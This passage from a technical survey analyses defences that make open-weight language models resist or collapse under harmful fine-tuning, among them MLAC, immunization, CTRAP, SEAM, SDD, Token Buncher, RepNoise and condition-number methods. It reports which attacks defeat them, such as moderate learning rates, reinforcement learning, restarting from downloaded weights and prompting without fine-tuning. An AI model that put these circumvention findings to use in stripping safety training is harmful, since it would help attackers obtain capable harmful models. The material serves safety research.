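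The blocked model could still learn the profession task. After fine-tuning on a small number of profession examples, it did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues caution that this comparison favors their method, because they had used profession data throughout the preparation to counterbalance the blocking. The result shows that a model's weights can make one task hard to learn and leave another easy, but not that the model could still learn a third task the defender had never considered.

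### From labels to sentences

The experiment involved one small model, one harmful task and one desired task, and Henderson and colleagues call it a first step. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) adapted MLAC to large language models by reversing the loss of a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model. The adapted version lost too much harmless ability, and its resistance varied across the areas of weapons-related knowledge it was meant to protect. The paper used MLAC as a baseline for another defence, so MLAC's inventors might have achieved better results.

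One likely reason for the difficulty is that harmful and harmless text are harder to separate than labels are. In the biography task, the harmful label has its own head, so the body can drop what that head needs while keeping what the profession head needs. A language model uses the same output, a prediction of the next fragment of text, for everything it writes. Harmful answers are mostly ordinary words in ordinary grammar, so training the model to predict them badly also trains it to predict ordinary English badly. The counterweight then has to protect the model's ability to predict the whole language instead of its performance on one classification task.

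Comparing a model with a random network also sets a different standard in text generation. A random network can learn something about gender from a few hundred biographies, but not how to write a coherent paragraph. To be no better than a random network at writing harmful answers, a language model must either keep refusing harmful requests or respond to them incoherently. Successful task blocking could therefore look very much like collapse to someone who read only the model's answers to harmful requests.

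### Collapse

The harsher meaning appeared in print before Rosati and colleagues' paper. *Shadow Alignment* (2023), which demonstrated how easily fine-tuning removes safety training, recommended self-destructing models as one of three protections for open models. It describes them in one line, "aligning them toward harmful content will destroy them", and credits Henderson and colleagues with discussing the same idea. But Henderson and colleagues had discussed a model that would be no help with a harmful task, and their definition does not require that the attempt destroy the model.

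Rosati and colleagues did not explain "self-destructing" in the first version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, but in the revised version they explained that a self-destructed model is incapable of any task. Wang and colleagues later made this total loss of ability their goal in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025).

Appendix C of the paper by Rosati and colleagues describes their own small trial of immunization on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They took 380 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, and used 300 for training and 80 for testing. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 (clearly harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The average before any attack was 1.22, because the model refused most of the questions, and they used that score as their threshold.

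The defence was a simple adversarial loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmless}}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(X), Y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(X',Y')\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(X'), Y'\big)$$

The revised paper prints the harmful dataset in both terms by mistake, so the formula above follows the first version. Training lowers the loss on harmless answers and raises it on harmful ones, with $\lambda = 0.1$ to keep the second effect small. The harmless answers were refusals that the original model wrote to the same harmful questions. Lowering the loss on these refusals rewards the model for declining a request about theft, but not for answering a question about history or for writing good English in general. The method also does not simulate any fine-tuning, so it is closer to the adversarial censoring that failed in Henderson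 and colleagues' experiment than to MLAC.

The attack was one pass through the harmful training pairs, four at a time. Here are the answers that the defended model gave to a question about how to clog someone's toilet:

| Step of harmful training | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A polite refusal |
| 25 | Nothing |
| 50 | Disconnected words |
| 75 | Disconnected words, beginning "a the the whole of your own, and the" |

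At step 75 the average harmfulness was 1.22, the same as before the attack. The model's answers had been fluent refusals at the start, but judging by this example, they were incoherent by the end. According to the caption of the sample answers in the revised paper, adversarial training "creates a self-destructing defence" because fluency degenerates as harmful training continues.

Rosati and colleagues also tested two of the other conditions. They measured stability by the loss on 100 passages of English web text, which was 3.87 for the original model, and they report that the defence preserved it. They tested trainability with 300 examples of turning a sentence about a video game into a structured record. The defended model did not learn this harmless task, and it seems to have broken down under harmful training, so the trial illustrates both of their reasons for wanting something better.

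The trial is weak evidence of resistance, as the paper acknowledges. The attack used 300 pairs in groups of four, so it ended at step 75, and the effect of further training is unknown. The final score of 1.22 also doesn't show whether harmfulness had risen above the threshold earlier. The paper reports tests at several learning rates, in which the model learned harmful behaviour at rates above 0.00008, and concludes that this defence is not even a useful baseline for later work. A forum summary with the same title, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, calls the trial a toy and directs readers to the same team's later defence, RepNoise. The team also warns researchers against building models that resist trivially because their quality has completely degraded.

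The trial is not strong evidence of collapse either. The published sample covers one harmful question, so the model may have lost the ability to write coherent English altogether, or it may have produced incoherent text only in response to harmful requests. The steady loss on web text does not settle this, because it measures how well a model predicts passages that people have already written. A model can do that tolerably and still go wrong when it has to continue from its own output. Rosati and colleagues themselves say that loss, even on a very large reference set, is too weak a test of stability.

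### Whether the contrast is fair to Henderson and colleagues

The two reasons Rosati and colleagues give are mostly not valid criticisms of Henderson and colleagues' work, though a reader could easily take them that way because they come right after a mention of that work.

Reason (A) is that some defenders want to keep harmless training possible. Henderson and colleagues at least allowed for this. In a footnote to their definition, they write that a self-destructing model should enable "high quality *predictions* or *fine-tunability* for desired tasks", and that their experiments explore only the predictions. A model that could identify professions but never learn anything new would therefore still satisfy the definition. They did, however, fine-tune the blocked model on professions, with good results, and listed other tasks as future work. Rosati and colleagues, in defining trainability,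 cite them as having shown that harmless training can remain possible. That is generous, since the only task tested was the one used as the counterweight, but the citation makes it hard to read (A) as a complaint about their method.

Reason (B), that the model may have to work after harmful training, comes closer to a real gap. Henderson describes a milder aim than collapse in his summary for a general audience, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023). He explains that the model worked well for its target task and behaved much like a randomly initialised one when an adversary tried to repurpose it for a harmful task. But the counterweight in MLAC protects the desired task only before the simulated attack. The update doesn't take into account whether the body can still identify professions after someone has trained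 it on gender. A model that collapsed under harmful training would therefore meet their definition just as well as one that stayed intact.

They may not have minded, since their ideas for future work include changing the model's architecture to hide "self-destruct triggers" in the network. That sounds much more like the collapse Rosati and colleagues had in mind than anything in the experiment does.

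Rosati and colleagues present the contrast between immunization and self-destruction as a choice of framing, and it is fairest when read as a comment on the term. "Self-destructing" does suggest a model that destroys itself, and *Shadow Alignment* had already understood it that way. Henderson and colleagues proposed blocking a task and tried to preserve what the rest of the network knew, so it would be unfair to conclude that they had proposed sacrificing the model. They did not report how well the blocked model identified professions after an attacker had trained it to identify gender.

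## Defences that make the model collapse on purpose

The groups that in 2025 began building language models designed to collapse did so because they had seen milder defences fail under longer or harder training. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), short for "collapse trap", makes the fullest case for this approach.

### The argument from general adaptability

Yi and colleagues argue that a defence against harmful fine-tuning has to disable the model's general abilities, but only in response to harmful training, because a permanently broken model is useless. Many defences are selective, meaning that they try to remove or suppress only the knowledge behind harmful answers. They leave the model's general adaptability intact, which is Yi and colleagues' term for its ability to follow instructions, reason and learn quickly from new examples. Harmful fine-tuning relies on this adaptability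 just as any other fine-tuning does, so the model can soon relearn the harmful behaviour from the attacker's data.

Yi and colleagues tested the claim about selective defences on Llama-2-7B. They used two defences: negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from harmful answers, and RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They then trained both defended models on 500 harmful examples and measured harmfulness on 500 new prompts. At first, both models were less harmful than an undefended one and had a higher loss on harmful data. But their loss then fell just as quickly as the undefended model's, and after about 400 steps the advantage was gone.

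This is good evidence that these two defences delay harmful training without stopping it, but it does not show why. The models may have relearned the behaviour through their general adaptability, or the defences may only have hidden knowledge that a little training uncovered again. Either would produce the same curves, so a better test would use a model that had never learned the knowledge. If it became harmful just as fast, general adaptability would be the likely cause. Yi and colleagues' explanation is most plausible for harmful answers that need no special knowledge. For example, one of their sample prompts asks for the worst curse words in the United States, and a defender could hardly remove that knowledge without damaging the model's ordinary vocabulary.

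The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because adaptability is only the ability to learn, while collapse removes every ability. The untrainable model in the earlier invented example blocked the attack without collapsing. Yi and colleagues cannot accept that solution, because they are writing for companies that sell fine-tuning to customers who need a model that learns. Their argument works best for a defender who insists on allowing harmless training and has given up on selective removal. Such a defender keeps Rosati and colleagues' reason (A) but gives up reason (B).

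### CTRAP: one simulated step towards "error"

To build the trap, Yi and colleagues express collapse as a loss:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p\big(e \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from ordinary dialogue, $y$ is its answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of $y$ before position $t$, and $e$ is one fixed token (a fragment of text), such as "error". The loss is low when the model gives $e$ a high probability at every position, whatever came before. A model that always gives "error" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, while one that always gives it a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 13.8.

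The defender does not want a low collapse loss at release, only after harmful training. The full objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(\theta; D_{\text{alignment}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}});\; D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The alignment loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The collapse loss simulates an attack. The defender computes the direction in which harmful data would push the weights, takes a hypothetical step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, and measures how close the model would then be to repeating "error". Training adjusts the real weights so that the hypothetical step brings the model closer to collapse. Yi and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1. Preparing the model this way takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety fine-tuning, but the defender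 has to do it only once.

Henderson and colleagues' method, MLAC, also simulates a future attack, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) places it in the same mathematical family as CTRAP. A defender using MLAC wants the simulated attack to end with a model that is bad at the harmful task, whereas one using CTRAP wants a model that is bad at everything.

A real attack takes hundreds of steps, but CTRAP simulates only one, so it depends on later steps continuing in roughly the same direction. Its performance also depends on the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. In a test with 100 harmful examples, harmfulness after the attack was 2.2 with $\alpha = 0.1$, but 12.2 with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10.8 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

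The main results are for Gemma2-9B, a Google model with nine billion weights. Each score is the percentage of question-and-answer pairs that a classifier flagged as harmful after the model was trained only on harmful data.

| Harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | RepNoise | NPO | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 22.6 | 21.2 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
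| 400 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 11.3 |

With 500 examples, CTRAP had a harmfulness score of 11.3, against 65.5 for the model with ordinary safety training. The two selective defences had almost stopped helping by then. The attacker made twenty passes through the data in batches of ten, so 500 examples took 1,000 training steps. CTRAP's score was flat up to 300 examples and then started to rise, and the table ends before showing where the rise would stop. CTRAP also had the lowest average harmfulness on Llama-2-7B (10.4, against 34.2 with ordinary safety training) and Qwen2-7B (1.5, against 22.4).

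The evidence that the model actually collapses is weaker. Yi and colleagues print one answer to a harmful question, which begins with "There are no" and then repeats "error". They also plot a "collapse loss" that rises sharply during harmful training, and take the rise as a sign of collapse. But by their formula, this loss should fall as the model collapses, so the plot must show something else, perhaps the ordinary loss on general text. Their main experiments do not measure performance on harmless tasks after harmful training.

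### SEAM: gradients in opposite directions

Wang and colleagues did make that measurement. Their defence, SEAM, does not simulate an attack. It works on the gradients, which give the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so that the loss falls. If $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data, SEAM's self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

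$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The defender minimises it. A first-order approximation explains why this should hurt an attacker. One step of harmful training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$, and the loss on harmless data becomes

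$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, a step of harmful training raises the harmless loss. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, each harmful step adds about 0.08 to the harmless loss. The approximation is symmetric, so a step of harmless training should also make the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The approximation holds only near the released weights, and the gradients may no longer oppose each other after a few hundred steps.

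Minimising the cosine is awkward, because the defender has to know how each gradient changes when the weights change. The complete table of those second derivatives, the Hessian, would have about 49 quintillion entries for a model of seven billion weights. Wang and colleagues avoid it by computing each gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights and using the difference. With $\delta$ for the direction of the shift and $\epsilon = 0.001$ for its size, the estimate is

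$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The complete loss has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = 1,\; \beta = 0.01$$

The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ is the negative logarithm of the loss on harmful answers, so minimising it makes the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needs more steps to bring the answers back, and every extra step further damages the rest of the model. The logarithm keeps this term from growing large enough to wreck the model before release. The refusal term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote to the same harmful questions.

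Wang and colleagues' training objective has no term that rewards the model for answering harmless questions well. It relies on refusals alone to protect the model's general ability, as did Rosati and colleagues' small trial. Wang and colleagues chose refusals because, in their experiments, they preserved general ability better than harmless data did. Without the refusal term, the model scored little better than chance on ability tests.

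When the self-destructive term was removed from the loss, attacks left general ability largely intact, so this term causes the collapse. Its weight, $\beta$, has a sharp threshold. After an attack with a learning rate of 0.0001, a model prepared with $\beta = 0.001$ had a harmfulness score of 0.0 and a general ability score of 25.1. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the scores were 67.5 and 47.3, so the attacker got a harmful model that was still largely capable.

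### SEAM on the four readings

Wang and colleagues attacked SEAM and the undefended Llama-2-7B model in the same way. A model that guessed would score about 25 on their tests of general ability.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, SEAM (%) | General ability, SEAM (%) | General ability, undefended (%) | Extra loss with SEAM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 2.6 | 47.9 | 51.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.00005 | 3.1 | 42.7 | 50.6 | 7.9 |
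| 0.00008 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 49.8 | 24.0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |

After harmful training at the highest learning rate, harmfulness was 0.0 with SEAM and 79.5 without it. At release, SEAM scored 50.8 on the ability tests and the undefended model 51.6, and after harmless training the two were about level. Any defender would hope for these three results. The exception is the fourth, performance on harmless tasks after harmful training. At the two highest learning rates, SEAM did about as well as guessing on tests unrelated to harm, so the collapse is general. This is stronger evidence of collapse than Rosati and colleagues' small trial gave.

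SEAM resists attacks at low learning rates and collapses at higher ones. After an attack at 0.00005, the model still fluently refused to answer a question about poisons. At 0.0001, it answered the same question with a long string of "to", "the" and stray punctuation. Harmfulness ended below a threshold of $\phi = 10$ in all these runs, but with the five-point margin from the earlier example, SEAM would count as useful after harmful training only at the lowest rate.

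### Irrelevant answers and injected noise

In *SDD* (self-degraded defence), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to produce collapse through ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or special loss. The defender pairs about 8,000 harmful questions with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying might be paired with a few sentences about a novelist. A program checks each pair and replaces any answer too close in meaning to its question.

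Chen and colleagues reason that harmful training makes the attacker's answers more likely and the model's original answers less likely. If the original answers are high-quality prose, this should damage the model's ability to write well. But an ordinary safety-trained model's original answers, its refusals, are also well written. Harmful training makes those less likely too, yet the undefended Llama-2 model kept its general ability in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues' theorem shows only that harmful training can reduce general ability under some conditions, so the explanation must be incomplete.

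In tests by Chen and colleagues on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the SDD model's score fell from 47.0 to 29.3 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 33.0 to 13.8 on a science test after harmful training. They do not give the undefended model's scores after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of the SDD model's answers got the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 80% of the undefended model's. Even before any attack, the SDD model responds to harmful questions with an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal. Chen and colleagues also offer a variant that states a refusal first.

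CTRAP, SEAM and SDD defend against an attacker who trains the model on example answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses an attacker who uses reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training strengthens the ones that a program scores highest. This only works if the answers differ. Feng and colleagues measure this variety by entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ comes next. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the training signal is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so the attacker has almost nothing to reinforce in a model that writes the same refusal every time.

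Token Buncher rewards the model for low entropy on harmful questions and for staying close to its original behaviour on harmless ones. The defender also trains the model to spread about 1% of the probability at each position in a refusal randomly over all the tokens it would not normally choose. This has no noticeable effect while the refusal remains much more likely. When an attacker's training pushes probability away from the refusal, it amplifies the random part, and the answer turns into gibberish.

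In Feng and colleagues' main tests, which covered three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, Token Buncher kept the rate of harmful answers below 2%, compared with 43% to 86% for undefended models. The rate rose to about 14% when the attacker's harmful questions differed a lot from the defender's. With Token Buncher, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on specialist questions with a malicious purpose after the attack than before it. Because the defender trains the noise only on harmful questions, this might be a collapse that affects only harmful answers and leaves harmless ability intact.

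### Between too weak and too strong

Wang and colleagues describe SEAM as creating a "no-win situation" for attackers. A weak attack does not bring out harmful answers, and a strong one ruins the model. They call the model compromised if harmfulness goes above 10 while general ability stays above 30, and report that none of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama-2-7B managed this. Some of their other experiments cross that line or come within half a point of it:

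| Attack on SEAM | Harmfulness (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, kinds of harm absent from the defender's data | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2,500 steps at a low learning rate | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 12,500 steps at a lower one | 9.9 | 39.2 |

These results are modest for an attacker, since comparable undefended models mostly score above 70 for harmfulness. The classifier is also unreliable on incoherent text. It gave a SEAM version of Qwen2.5-3B a harmfulness score of 52.5 when the model's general ability had fallen to 25.7, and Wang and colleagues note that answers with high scores can be uninformative. Still, the Llama-3.2-3B result leaves the attacker with a somewhat harmful model that has kept four-fifths of the undefended model's ability. Longer training alone did not defeat the defence on Llama-2-7B,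 which had collapsed completely after 50,000 steps. The defence seems weakest against moderate attacks, which are strong enough to increase harmfulness but too mild to destroy the model.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trap against some attackers who knew about it and tried to preserve the model's capability. Harmfulness stayed below 10 in those tests. The researchers leave unresolved whether the trap stops attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving capability.

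Feng and colleagues' results for reinforcement learning suggest that such attacks are a real problem. The team tested CTRAP and SEAM alongside their own defence. The next table gives their figures for Qwen2.5-7B under one of the four algorithms.

| Measure (%) | Undefended | CTRAP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before any attack | 89.4 | 60.2 | 36.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro), before any attack | 57.2 | 27.6 | 47.1 |
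| Harmful answers after the attack | 78.6 | 68.7 | 71.9 |
| Malicious specialist questions, before the attack | 15.0 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Malicious specialist questions, after the attack | 65.4 | 53.4 | 53.3 |

After the attack, both defended models gave mostly harmful answers and got more than half of the specialist questions right, so neither had collapsed. A likely reason is that both defences oppose the gradient from training on fixed harmful answers, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and so moves the weights in other directions.

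A loss of ability before any attack would be just as damaging to the case for these defences, because it would count as a failure of stability. The evidence on this loss conflicts. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on their four tests only from 65.9 to 63.3. They had searched for the best learning rate for that model, whereas Feng and colleagues, who have a rival method to promote, used default settings. The tests also differ: a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without writing anything, but school mathematics requires several correct sentences in a row.

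Zloczower and colleagues ran ordinary harmful fine-tuning for longer. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, with three passes through 9,000 harmful pairs. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Some models became harmful only as they lost general ability, which is the aim of a collapse defence. But on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended model on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT gives gibberish a low score, so the CTRAP and SDD versions had probably not collapsed into gibberish. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the limits of the simulated attack. CTRAP shapes what happens one step from the released weights, and nothing maintains that effect once an attacker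 has moved the weights much further. They did not test SEAM.

Collapse also happens only if the attacker trains the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers to 73% of BeaverTails questions from a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had a similar result: their attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Adding more varied refusals to the defender's training reduced the success rate to 36%. Rosati and colleagues' framework does not cover such attacks, but an attacker who can use one is not in a no-win situation.

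### The downloaded file survives

Collapse ruins only the copy of the model being fine-tuned. The attacker still has the weights they downloaded and can start again from them with different settings. The failed run wastes little compute, since the main attacks on SEAM took only 250 steps.

Because an attacker can make unlimited copies of the model, the defence has to ruin every attack that someone could afford to try. Ruining most attacks would be a strong deterrent if the attacker had only one attempt. Suppose one combination of settings in twenty gives a harmful model that still works, and each run costs $10. An attacker who tries settings at random would need twenty runs on average, costing $200. The intermediate results for SEAM therefore matter more than the complete collapse at the highest learning rates.

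Collapse still has some value. An attacker can respond to a defence that only resists by training harder, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, harmfulness under RepNoise rose steeply with the learning rate. Against SEAM, training harder on the same harmful data destroys the model, so the attacker has fewer settings that might work. The surviving copy is also less of a problem for a fine-tuning service, where the customer pays for each attempt and the company can notice a series of broken models. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for that situation. The objection is strongest for published weights, which Wang and colleagues explicitly include.

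They also claim that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. To test this, they took a Llama-2-7B model whose general ability score had fallen to 24.5 and trained it further on 10,000 examples, using harmless data, harmful data or an equal mixture. Each run made fifty passes through the data, for a total of 500,000 examples, compared with 1,000 in the attack. The best score was 25.8, with the mixture, compared with 51.6 for the original model. Harmfulness stayed at or near zero.

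This is decent evidence that simple retraining fails. Wang and colleagues suggest that full restoration may take about as many resources as training from scratch, but they tried only one learning rate and trained repeatedly on small sets of questions and answers. A larger and more varied body of text might work better. An attacker who has the original download has little reason to repair the model, because starting again from that download is easier. Restoration matters to people who have only the fine-tuned copy, such as a customer whose data contained unnoticed harmful examples.

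## Defences that resist harmful training without collapse

If a customer accidentally includes a few harmful examples in their training data, a model that fails to learn the harmful part and keeps everything else would serve them better than one that self-destructs. Researchers have tried to build such a model by scrambling its internal representations of harmful content, by training it against simulated attacks, and by reshaping the loss so that harmful training is slow. Yi and colleagues would expect all of these methods to fail, because they leave the model's general ability to learn intact. In tests so far, the defences have delayed harmful training, sometimes by a useful amount, but none has stopped it.

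### Representation Noising and TAR

Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Harmful fine-tuning is quick partly because these representations already contain most of the information needed for a harmful answer. Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and co-authors published in 2024 as a follow-up to their paper on immunization, trains the model until its representations of harmful text resemble random noise. It also trains the model on harmless text to preserve its other abilities. An attacker should then have to rebuild the missing information, which takes longer than training the model to stop refusing.

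*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* compared TAR, a defence by Tamirisa and co-authors (2024), with Henderson and colleagues' MLAC. Like MLAC, TAR prepares the weights by simulating attacks, and a separate term in the loss keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

Neither RepNoise nor TAR has done well in other teams' tests. Yi and colleagues found that RepNoise was barely better than ordinary safety training after 500 harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR had reduced its model's score on a knowledge test by more than half before any attack. Nguyen and colleagues trained TAR and RepNoise versions of Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data. After five epochs at a low learning rate, a classifier flagged 42.6% of the TAR model's answers as harmful.

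RepNoise did better in that run, but its results depend heavily on the random seed. The 20-epoch scores given earlier, 15.7 for RepNoise and 27.5 for BECON, came from a single seed. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed close to 25. RepNoise's apparent success at a learning rate of 0.00005, a score of 9.6, was also luck, since the other two seeds gave 46.2 and 42.2. A defender who released a RepNoise model after one good test could easily have released a weak one.

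Another problem with the original evidence for RepNoise is that the datasets used to prepare, attack and test the model overlapped. Qi and co-authors pointed this out in their 2025 study of how durable such safeguards are, and Nguyen and colleagues confirmed it. A defence can look stronger than it is when the attacker uses examples the defender has already seen, which the generalization condition is meant to rule out. Nguyen and colleagues used three separate datasets.

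These comparisons are not entirely neutral, because Yi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues were both promoting defences of their own. Much of the work on TAR also targeted weapons-related knowledge, so a broad collection of harmful questions may not show TAR at its best. But the results agree with Casper and colleagues' finding that the best defences last several hundred steps under outside attack.

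### The condition number

A different approach leaves the harmful knowledge where it is and makes the path to it slow. It relies on the shape of the loss. With only two weights, the loss is like the height of a landscape whose map coordinates are the weights, and training moves downhill. The Hessian describes how sharply the ground curves in each direction. The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest:

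$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here is a simple landscape with its lowest point at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a\,w_1^2 + b\,w_2^2\big)$$

Its curvatures are $a$ and $b$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - \eta a$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \eta b$. Suppose that both weights start at 1, that $a = 10$, and that $\eta = 0.1$. The first weight reaches its best value in a single step. The second depends on $b$:

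| Curvatures | Condition number | $w_2$ after 1 step | $w_2$ after 10 steps | $w_2$ after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

When the condition number is 2, the landscape is a fairly round bowl and training finishes almost immediately. When it is 100, the landscape is a long, narrow valley, and after 100 steps the second weight still has more than a third of the way to go to its best value. Raising the learning rate does not help much, because above 0.2 the first weight overshoots by more at every step and training diverges. The attacker has to keep the steps small enough for the steepest direction, and so needs many of them to make progress along the flattest.

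The same relation holds for any number of weights if the loss has a bowl-like shape (strong convexity) and the learning rate suits it:

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\, \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ are the best possible weights. A large $\kappa$ makes the factor in brackets close to 1, so the guaranteed progress per step is tiny.

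### Slow for one task and fast for another

Zheng and colleagues apply this idea in a setting simple enough for exact analysis. The model consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of features, and a last layer, which turns the features into an answer. They assume that the extractor is linear, so it can only stretch, rotate and mix the input's features. They also assume that the attacker keeps the extractor fixed and trains a new last layer. The Hessian for the harmful task is then

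$$H_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) = \theta^\top K_{\text{harmful}}\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the extractor and $K_{\text{harmful}}$ describes how much the features of the harmful inputs vary, separately and together. The harmless task has the same formula with its own $K$. The defender controls $\theta$, which appears in both, and has to find one extractor that makes $\kappa$ large for the harmful task and small for the harmless one.

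An extractor can raise the condition number $\kappa$ for the harmful task while lowering it for the harmless one when the two kinds of data vary in different directions. For example, with two features, the harmful data might have values of 10 and 1 in $K$ and the harmless data 1 and 10, so both tasks start with $\kappa = 10$. If the extractor multiplies the first feature by $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2), the curvatures become 100 and 1 for the harmful task and 10 and 10 for the harmless one, so $\kappa$ rises to 100 for the harmful task and falls to 1 for the harmless one. If both kinds of data varied in the same way, any extractor would change both condition numbers equally.

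The stretch also doesn't destroy any information. The harmful task can still be learned exactly as well as before, only more slowly.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if $\kappa$ for the harmful task is much larger with the extractor than on the raw inputs, $\kappa$ for the harmless task is no larger than on the raw inputs, and the model still does the harmless task well. The comparison with raw inputs resembles Henderson and colleagues' comparison with a random network, since both test whether the released model gives the attacker a head start. But the only harmless task in the definition is the one the defender pretrained the model on, and how easily the model relearns that task is little evidence of how easily it would learn a new one.

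To find the extractor, they add two penalties to the ordinary loss. With $\overline{\sigma^2}$ for the average of the squared curvatures, these are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H) = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big)$$

The defender applies the penalty $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ to the harmful task. This penalty shrinks as the smallest curvature falls further below the average, and in the two-feature example the stretch lowers it from 0.04 to 0.0004. The defender applies a second penalty, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$, to the harmless task. It reaches zero when all curvatures are equal, and the stretch lowers it from 24.75 to 0. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction. They acknowledge that the guarantee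 may not hold when the defender minimizes both penalties and the ordinary loss together, as the method requires.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method with linear models on a dataset of handwritten digits, treating recognising one digit as the harmful task and recognising another as the harmless one. It succeeded on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Optimising the condition numbers directly, without the special penalties, failed on 32.

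### From linear models to deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, so the theory does not cover them. Zheng and colleagues tried the method anyway on two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They changed only the last blocks of each network. The stand-ins for harmful tasks were recognising car models and identifying the country where a photo was taken.

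| Network and "harmful" task | Harmful condition number, relative to the original | ImageNet condition number, relative to the original | ImageNet accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
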